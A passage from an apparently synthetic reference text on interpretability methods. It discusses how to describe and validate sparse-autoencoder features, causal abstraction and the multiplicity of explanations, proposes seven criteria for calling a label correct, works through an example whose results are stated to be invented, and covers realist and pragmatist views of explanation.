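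Activations are still some guide to what neurons do, since the most effective groups were also chosen from activations, although they had the advantage of using the test's own inputs. The descriptions were at least part of the problem. The neuron labelled "days of the week" fired for days that followed the word "on", but also for "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". Another, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", fired about as strongly for major changes. The labels describe single neurons, so the results do not carry over directly to SAE features.

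### Describing a feature by its effects

If labels written from activating inputs are poor guides to a feature's effects, a researcher can write labels from the effects instead. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried two ways. One is to hold the feature at a high value while the model reads 32 random snippets of text, and list the tokens whose scores as the next token change most. The other needs no text. It multiplies the feature's direction $\mathbf{d}$, after normalisation, by $W_U$, the matrix that the model uses to turn its last list of numbers into a score for every token:

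$$\mathbf{s}=W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{d}).$$

The highest entries of $\mathbf{s}$ belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most directly. In both cases, a language model then turns the list of tokens into a description.

The researchers gave every description two tests. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. For the output test, the researchers increased the feature's activation while the model continued prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two random features. A judge then had to pick the set of texts that matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing right. Descriptions based on inputs did better on the input test and those based on outputs did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15 to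 30 percentage points. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues read and compared the two kinds of description for 100 SAE features of Gemma-2 2B. The descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, the description from outputs was a more general version of the other, and for another 23, the two covered different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. The descriptions therefore differed for 59 features, and the share may be higher for features in general because the comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests.

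The two explanations in most of these pairs answer different questions, so they don't compete. One feature fires on text about business and competition and makes the model more likely to write about war. Both descriptions are right, and together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A researcher needs the description from inputs to monitor for a certain kind of text, and the description from outputs to steer the model.

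A feature's effects can also help when no known input activates it. The researchers took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as never firing and built prompts using the tokens each one promotes or suppresses. They activated 62% of the features from the model's main stream of activations (the residual stream), but only 9.1% of those from its MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start-of-text marker and one other token. Such a prompt shows that the feature can fire, but not what it responds to in ordinary text.

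### Reading a feature from its weights

An SAE feature has one set of weights that determines when it fires and another that determines what it adds to the layer. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare both with the model's vocabulary. If $\mathbf{w}$ is the feature's list of input weights and $W_E$ is the table that gives each token its initial list of numbers, the two sets of scores are

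$$\text{reads: } W_E\,\mathbf{w}, \qquad \text{writes: } W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{d}).$$

For a weekday feature in an early layer, high reading scores for "Monday" and "lundi" and a low one for "Faraday" would favour the explanation based on meaning over the one based on spelling. These scores can be calculated without running any text through the network. They are less useful in deeper layers, where the feature receives what earlier layers have computed from the tokens. Liu and Deng also calculate how the feature affects the next attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text. A feature can help direct attention without matching any recognisable group of tokens.

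Liu and Deng counted a feature as having a token-level meaning if its top tokens had similar spellings and similar representations, and its scores were concentrated on few tokens. On average, 24% of features in Gemma-2 2B and 26% in Gemma-2 9B had a token-level meaning on the writing side. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs. They set each cutoff at the median of one layer, so at most half of that layer's features could pass. The pattern across layers is more informative, because it changed little when they moved the cutoffs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the reading side passed often in early layers and rarely after the first third of the network, while the writing side rose from almost nothing to more than 50% in the last layer. Early features in that model seem easier to describe by the tokens they recognise, and late ones by the tokens they predict.

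To check the writing scores, Liu and Deng set features to zero on texts that strongly activated them and measured the change in the score of an associated token. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing a feature with a clear meaning had a larger effect than removing a feature of matched size without one. This is good evidence that later layers do not simply undo the effect predicted from the weights, but weaker evidence about what else the feature does, because Liu and Deng measured only the token with the largest predicted effect.

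### How many explanations can pass

Explaining one feature is often a step towards explaining a whole computation as an algorithm. Causal abstraction is the theory of when an algorithm correctly describes what a network does. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the central condition as

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i))=\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

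Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. For each intervention $i$ on the network, $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm. Under this condition, changing the network and then translating its activations gives the same result as making the matching change in the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement alone does not show where in the network each variable is located. Researchers therefore usually also assign each variable its own group of neurons.

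Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests of this kind leave only one explanation. They used networks small enough to check almost exhaustively. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, and it computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. XOR has many possible algorithms, such as these two:

| $x$ | $y$ | $x$ or $y$ | $x$ and $y$ | $x$ and not $y$ | $y$ and not $x$ | XOR |
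|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One algorithm computes the third and fourth columns and answers 1 when only the third is 1. Another computes the fifth and sixth and answers 1 when either is 1. The two algorithms always give the same answers but compute different intermediate values, so one might expect interventions to show which algorithm the network uses.

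Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and accepted the interpretation if the gates' values were consistent with the activations from layer to layer. They found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for neurons that could represent the intermediate values with an IIA of 100%. They found 159 ways to do this, including at least one for each algorithm.

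The researchers call most of these explanations incompatible because the explanations propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A disagreement about an algorithm's location is smaller than one about the algorithm itself, so the totals overstate how many different accounts of the computation survived. A circuit can also compute XOR by itself without being the part that the whole network relies on. XOR has only four input combinations, to which the researchers added a little noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. When they trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates.

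Larger networks had more competing explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can run such a search on a language model, so we don't know how many explanations would pass in one. Whether people should look for a single explanation depends on what they want to use it for.

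### Maps that can fit any algorithm

A variable may not correspond to particular neurons, so researchers often apply a reversible map to a layer's activations, swap part of the result, and then apply the inverse map. Most allow only linear maps, usually rotations. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the maps to be linear, and some features may have a more complicated form.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without any limit on the map from activations to an algorithm's variables, causal abstraction lets any algorithm for a task fit any network that solves it, under a few conditions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, that for every output, each layer has some setting that produces it, and that the network is big enough to hold the algorithm's variables.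 The first condition helps explain the result, because if a layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can recover the input and assign whatever values the algorithm needs.

The same paper shows that this can happen in practice. The task was to complete sentences with the right name. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, the researchers reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights. Those models cannot do the task, so training the map must have supplied much of the computation that the score seemed to show in the model.

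One response is to restrict the maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to think that the feature has a linear form. Without such a reason, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in return for a higher IIA. Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even under a contrived map, but they deny that this explains much. In their view, a good explanation should also predict what the network does with new inputs, and a map unrelated to how the network works is unlikely to help with that. The name task supports their view, because the IIA was low when the test used names that were not in the map's training data.

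*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three other restrictions: giving each variable its own group of components, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and changing several variables at once. According to the paper, these reduce the problem but do not remove it.

### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting the map to linear functions does not guarantee a correct explanation, as the neuron with no outgoing connections shows. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, $(g,n)$. The first is the inert gender neuron, with −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". The model predicts a plural verb when $n$ is above zero, and $n$ is −0.5 for both words because both are singular. Now test the direction halfway between the two, $\mathbf{u}=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, by copying the value along $\mathbf{u}$ from a sentence about a woman into one about a man:

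$$(-1,-0.5)+\big[\mathbf{u}\cdot(2,0)\big]\,\mathbf{u}=(-1,-0.5)+(1,1)=(0,\,0.5).$$

The second number is now positive, so the model predicts "are" instead of "is". The swap makes it look as if the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural, but the model never uses gender that way. *Parasite Features* calls a direction a parasite feature if it joins a part of the network that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated part that changes the output. Its experiments found a false link like this between gender and verbs in a real language model, Pythia-1b.

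The carry is a more worrying case, because researchers could reasonably expect to find this variable. Rotations had failed to locate it in Llama 3.1 8B, but a slightly more flexible linear map found a direction along which swaps changed the tens digit as predicted. However, when the researchers removed the two dimensions that the map used, the model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% before. Removing two random dimensions also had almost no effect. The researchers note that networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't use that direction to carry. They could also use the carry to change answers by amounts other than 10, which no sensible method of addition would do.

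This danger is greatest when researchers search for a direction that passes the test. It is much smaller for a neuron, or for a feature from an SAE trained without reference to the task. An SAE could still combine two unrelated directions in one feature, so it is worth removing the feature as well as swapping its value. A successful swap shows that the feature can control the answer, while a drop in accuracy after removal suggests that the model normally relies on it.

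### Matching the intervention to the disagreement

Which test helps depends on what the rival explanations disagree about:

| Rival explanations | A test that could separate them |
|---|---|
| the feature fires on days of the week, or only on their English names | run "lundi" |
| the model uses the feature to predict the next day, or to find rhymes | swap the feature's value in both tasks |
| the carry comes from adding the last digits, or from comparing the answer's last digit | change the answer's last digit inside the network |

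Swapping one English weekday for another will never settle the disagreement in the first row, and neither will new texts settle the one in the last row. The test for the last row also requires finding where the network stores the answer's last digit, which means relying on another claim about a feature that could be wrong.

Even a well-chosen intervention supports claims only about the conditions in which it was tested. Joshi and colleagues give the example of changing a model's activations to make it refuse requests. If this works on the tested prompts, it shows that the change causes refusals on those prompts, but not that the model normally refuses by the same mechanism or that the change will still work on a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the model's safeguards).

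## Criteria for calling an explanation correct

Background knowledge, interventions, and inputs on which two explanations make different predictions each rule out a different kind of wrong explanation, so a researcher who wants to call a label correct has to decide which of these are needed to support that claim. The seven criteria below are one way to decide. Each comes from earlier work, but the combination is this reference's proposal, and nobody has tested whether labels that meet all seven are more reliable than labels that don't.

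### The seven criteria

1. State which inputs the claim covers, how the researcher reads the feature and what value counts as firing. The study of BERT showed why the inputs matter. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, add that claims are comparable only if they fix the distribution of inputs, the standard of accuracy and the method of reading.
2. Use a score that falls when a description is too broad and when it is too narrow, such as correlation, F1 or IoU. This comes from the tests of metrics by Oikarinen and colleagues.
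3. Test the feature on separating inputs and report the rivals that survive. Carnap's question about the unicorn is the model for the test, and Mitchell's version spaces are the model for the report.
4. If rivals agree on every covered input, check whether background knowledge makes them equivalent, in the sense that Jung and colleagues define. If it does, treat them as one explanation for the purpose of prediction.
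5. Use interventions to support any claim about how the network computes the feature or what it uses the feature for, as Huang and colleagues did in their audit of GPT-4's labels.
6. Check that the explanation distinguishes the feature from similar ones, as McCann proposes.
7. Compare the simplicity of explanations only within a declared vocabulary. Goodman's "bleen" shows why, and Scorzato asks for a similar declaration from scientific theories.

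The method of reading belongs in the list because it can change the result a great deal. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a single number $h$ represents two properties of the input. Suppose $h=f_1-f_2$, where $f_1$ is 1 if a text mentions a weekday, $f_2$ is 1 if it mentions a month, and each is 1 on a random 1% of texts. If a researcher replaces negative values of $h$ with zero, the result equals $f_1$ except when a text mentions both, and it accounts for about 99% of the variance in $f_1$. The best linear reading accounts for only half of that variance, however rare the two properties are. A researcher who reported only the linear result might conclude that the network represents weekdays poorly.

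### Days of the week, with invented results

Suppose the feature that fired on "Monday", "Tuesday" and "Friday" belongs to a model trained on English and French. The results that follow are invented.

The researcher limits the claim to English and French words on news sites. They measure the feature's activation at the last token of each word and count the feature as firing when the activation is above a tenth of its maximum. In a random sample of 200,000 words, it fires on 400.

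| Explanation | Words it applies to | Of these, words that activate the feature | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| names of days | 390 | 372 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| English names of days | 330 | 320 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| capitalised words ending in -day | 390 | 324 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| words to do with time | 6,000 | 380 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.12 |

"Words to do with time" has the highest recall, and "English names of days" has the highest precision. The spelling label tied with the weekday label on the original six words, but it does worse on this sample. Only four of the sample's 60 words like "Holiday" activate the feature, and the label misses the French names of days, which have neither the ending nor the capital letter.

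One rival explanation, "names of days, when they refer to days", still has the same concept vector as "names of days", because every name of a day in the sample refers to a day. The researcher writes 20 sentences about people, bands and books called Friday, Sunday or Wednesday. The feature fires in 18 of them, which is strong evidence against the rival.

Two other descriptions agree with "names of days" on every covered word. The first, "names of working days or weekend days", is equivalent if the ontology puts every day in one of those two groups, so the researcher treats it as the same explanation. The second, "English and French names of days", is not equivalent, because the ontology also contains "Montag", the German word for Monday. The researcher must either extend the claim to German and test it, or report that neither explanation has been ruled out.

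Next, the researcher sets the feature to zero. On prompts like "The day after Tuesday is", the model's accuracy drops from 98% to 96%. Zeroing other active features of similar strength causes the same drop. On prompts like "We met on Tuesday", the probability that the next word is "morning", "afternoon", "evening" or "night" falls from 20% to 8%, while zeroing the other features leaves it at 18% or more. The feature therefore seems to help the model predict a part of the day, and the test provides no evidence that the model relies on it to name the next day.

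Comparing the feature with similar ones reveals a mistake in the description. A judge who reads "names of days" can easily tell texts that activate this feature from texts that activate a feature for months, but can only guess when the other feature fires on names of days in opening hours and television listings. The researcher's feature does not fire in such lists, which accounts for 15 of the 18 names of days it missed in the sample. The researcher adds "except in lists of times" to the description and scores it on a fresh sample of the same size, because the old one prompted the change. Precision is now 0.98 and recall is still 0.93.

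Finally, someone suggests replacing "names of days" with a list of the 14 English and French words. The ontology's vocabulary can express "names of days" with one class name, while the list needs 14 names and 13 uses of "or", so the researcher keeps the shorter wording and reports which vocabulary it uses. In a vocabulary of tokens, which has no class for days, the list might be the only option. The two wordings agree on every covered word, so choosing between them provides no evidence about how the network stores the names.

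The researcher can now write:

> On English and French news sites, this feature fires on names of days of the week, whatever they refer to, except in lists of times (precision 0.98, recall 0.93, random sample of 200,000 words). We did not test other languages, so we cannot rule out the narrower explanation "English and French names of days". Removing the feature makes the model less likely to predict a part of the day after the name of a day. We found no special effect on naming the next day, and we did not test how earlier layers compute the feature.

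This much work makes sense only for the few features on which something depends, such as a feature in a monitor for deception.

### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues use "feature" for a property of the input that a network may represent. They grade six claims a researcher might make about a feature by strength. The last column applies these claims to the invented example.

| Level | What the researcher asserts | Weekday example |
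|---|---|---|
| representation | the activations carry some information about the property | supported |
| accessibility | a stated kind of decoder recovers the property within a stated error | supported, if the decoder may miss a tenth of the variance |
| identification | the method has found the property's own direction, apart from order, sign and scale | not tested |
| functional substitution | the model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations | not tested |
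| causal deployment | changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | effect found, pathway not tested |
| mechanistic faithfulness | the explanation predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to | not tested |

An explanation can satisfy one level without satisfying all the levels below it. For example, a decoder can recover a property accurately even when the data do not determine that property's direction.

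An old result about BERT shows why it helps to keep the levels separate. Joshi and colleagues recount that a linear probe could read a word's part of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy, which many people took to mean that BERT uses parts of speech. But similar probes also did well at predicting labels assigned at random, and removing the information the probes relied on barely affected BERT's predictions. Joshi and colleagues also checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers against the evidence. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, often because of verbs such as "encodes". They acknowledge that some of these verbs may just be conventional in the field.

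Two rival labels can reach the same level, so a claim's level isn't enough to tell which label is right. Researchers should therefore report each claim with its level and any rival labels they haven't ruled out.

### Explanatory virtues

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) ask which of two competing explanations to prefer. They begin with two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed seemingly valid but contradictory mechanisms for the same model. They propose judging explanations by their virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Any explanation of a network's mechanism must make testable predictions and give a chain of causes. For choosing between explanations that do both, they consider fruitfulness, being hard to vary, and simplicity the most important virtues.

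The accuracy of an explanation $E$ is the probability it assigns to the data it was fitted to, $P(\mathbf{x}_T\mid E)$. Its fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to data that nobody had when it was written, $P(\mathbf{x}_I\mid E)$. Rival explanations are equally accurate, so of the two, only fruitfulness can give a reason to prefer one.

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves

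$$\mathrm{hv}(E)=\log P(\mathbf{x}_T\mid E)-k(E),$$

where $k(E)$ measures its complexity. Suppose that a weekday feature sometimes fires on "Faraday", and someone wants to change the label to "days of the week, or Faraday". If the feature does what an explanation predicts on 90% of inputs, correcting one mistake raises the first term by $\log_2(0.9/0.1)\approx 3.2$ bits. Picking one word from a vocabulary of 50,000 costs 15.6 bits, so the edit is worthwhile only if it corrects at least five mistakes. This gives a principled way to tell a misfire from a wrong label. But it considers only small edits. "Capitalised words ending in -day" is a long way from "days of the week", and each may be better than everything close to it.

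Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They acknowledge that these can rank explanations differently and that nobody has settled which one interpretability needs. Their formula for description length depends on a background theory, which serves much the same purpose as a declared vocabulary. They go further than the seven criteria by treating simplicity as a sign of truth.

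They also value explanations that share parts and follow from general laws. The seven criteria don't cover this, so a million labels could each meet all seven and still have neither property. They compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved.

### Does one explanation have to be the true one?

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is a true explanation to find. They reason that a network that handles new data well must have learned some internal structure. The "ur-explanation" is their term for the ideal account of the network's behaviour in terms of that structure. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the network's activations at every layer as well as its outputs. They accept that faithfulness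 is not enough, since a list of every multiplication the network performs would match perfectly but wouldn't help anyone understand it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an argument that philosophers use to defend belief in electrons. Physics predicts new observations so well that its success would be a miracle if its theories were far from true. They argue that neural networks likewise predict new data too well for their internal representations to have nothing to do with the world. They also argue that if an explanation predicts the activations at each layer, including under interventions, its success would be a miracle if it were far from the ur-explanation. They conclude that we should believe in features as real variables and that the ur-explanation is unique.

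The second step works only if wrong explanations rarely pass the tests. Méloux and colleagues found more than 45,000 explanations that passed in one tiny network, most of them incompatible with one another, so wrong explanations could easily pass there. A realist can reply that the task was unusually simple, and that a wrong explanation would be unlikely to pass tests on thousands of varied inputs and interventions. That is a fair reply for larger tasks, though nobody has shown that only one explanation would pass. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that the significance tests people run in practice may be much too weak to establish faithfulness.

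Two explanations can also seem to compete when each describes part of the truth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a part of a model that seems to retrieve facts about Paris. This part may be one of several mechanisms that produce the answer together, and it is hard to tell whether it could produce the answer alone.

Pragmatists say that any explanation is good enough if it serves its purpose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes this view. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper gives a similar example from neural networks, in which a simple probe had some success at reading the sentiment of film reviews from a BERT with random weights. It recommends comparing every finding with what the same method finds in a randomised network. It also asks researchers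 to declare in advance which questions the explanation must answer and how often each comes up, what forms of explanation they allow, and how they measure mistakes. By this standard, two explanations that differ only on questions that never come up are equally good.

The paper distinguishes two reasons why too many explanations fit. Sometimes the data constrain the explanations too little, and the remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation. In other cases the network has several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour, and the remedy is more targeted interventions. Preferring the simplest explanation may not help in either case. Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They note that physicists accept both the Lagrangian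 and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities and make the same predictions.

Joshi and colleagues raise the best objection to pragmatism. Researchers usually test an explanation on a substitute for the task they care about, and success on the substitute is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass there and fail on the real task. For example, a deception label might work well on stories about liars and miss the model's own lies. A pragmatist who wants a reliable monitor therefore has to distinguish explanations that work on both tasks from those that work only on the substitute, just as a realist would. Accepting multiple explanations is also risky when people use them as official evidence. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts that explanations need not be unique, then varies seven choices in the analysis and traces their effect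 on a statement for regulators. It concludes that evidence about circuits is not robust to changes that a reasonable analyst could have made.

Constructive empiricism, which Bas van Fraassen set out in 1980, lies between the two. It requires a theory to be empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with everything observable. Accepting a theory means believing that it is adequate and committing to use it, without believing its claims about unobservable things. On this view, simplicity can justify using a theory but isn't evidence that it is true.

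In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) explain a whole model with a readable set of rules that must agree with the model on every recorded observation. When a new observation conflicts with the rules, an algorithm revises them until they agree again, and the researchers document each choice for outside auditors. They don't claim that the model itself follows these rules.

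Perfect agreement is too strict a standard for short labels. The final description of the weekday feature still makes mistakes, so it would fail, and the only labels that passed might be long lists of exceptions. But the commitment to revise is worth adopting. What counts as hidden is also less clear for a network than for physics, because a researcher can read every weight and activation. Müller and colleagues let the researcher decide what counts as an observation. If that includes the results of interventions, an empirically adequate explanation must pass nearly all the tests a realist would set.

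For most features, then, the three positions lead to the same experiments. They differ only when competing explanations make the same predictions for every input and intervention that anyone could test. In that case, a realist can still say that one explanation is truer, while a pragmatist sees nothing left to decide. The seven criteria are neutral on this question because they require a list of the explanations that haven't been ruled out, which can contain more than one.

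### Two objections

One objection is that rivals never run out, as the "grue"-like labels showed, so no explanation could ever count as correct.

A random sample lets the researcher limit how much those rivals can matter without listing any of them. In the invented sample, "names of days" was wrong about 46 words: it applied to 18 that did not activate the feature and missed 28 that did. A perfect explanation must disagree with it on exactly those 46 words in the sample, and on about 0.02% of all the words the claim covers. Although that rate is small, 46 is more than a tenth of the 400 words that activated the feature. Even if the label had been right about every word in the sample, its true error rate could have been as high as 3 in 200,000, with 95% confidence.

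The limit applies only to ordinary text. Someone trying to defeat a monitor will look for the rare inputs on which its label fails, so the researcher also needs to test specific rival explanations. A rival is worth testing if there is some reason to suspect it, such as a shared spelling, a language that is rare in the training data, or a neighbouring feature with a similar direction.

The other objection is that an explanation in English needs interpreting too. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to a first meeting with an alien civilisation, where a word that seems to mean "cold" might refer to temperature or discomfort, or be a metaphor. The label "names of days" is clearer, but readers may disagree about whether it includes "Mon.", "Christmas Day" or "yesterday". Even if the label is translated into logic, the names of the classes still need interpreting.

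The label needs to be clear only on the inputs that the claim covers. The researcher can publish it with examples and rulings on borderline words, then ask two people who haven't seen the activations to apply it separately. Words they disagree on count as undecided. If they disagree on ten words in the sample, a five-word advantage for one explanation doesn't show that it is better.

Some features may not match any idea people already have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard this as a serious threat to interpretability, since the field depends on networks having few important concepts that people cannot understand. If a feature matches no existing idea, every label in the chosen vocabulary will score badly, and the researcher should report that no explanation passed. The researcher could also coin a word for the feature and define it by examples, but the new word would need the same tests as any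 other label.
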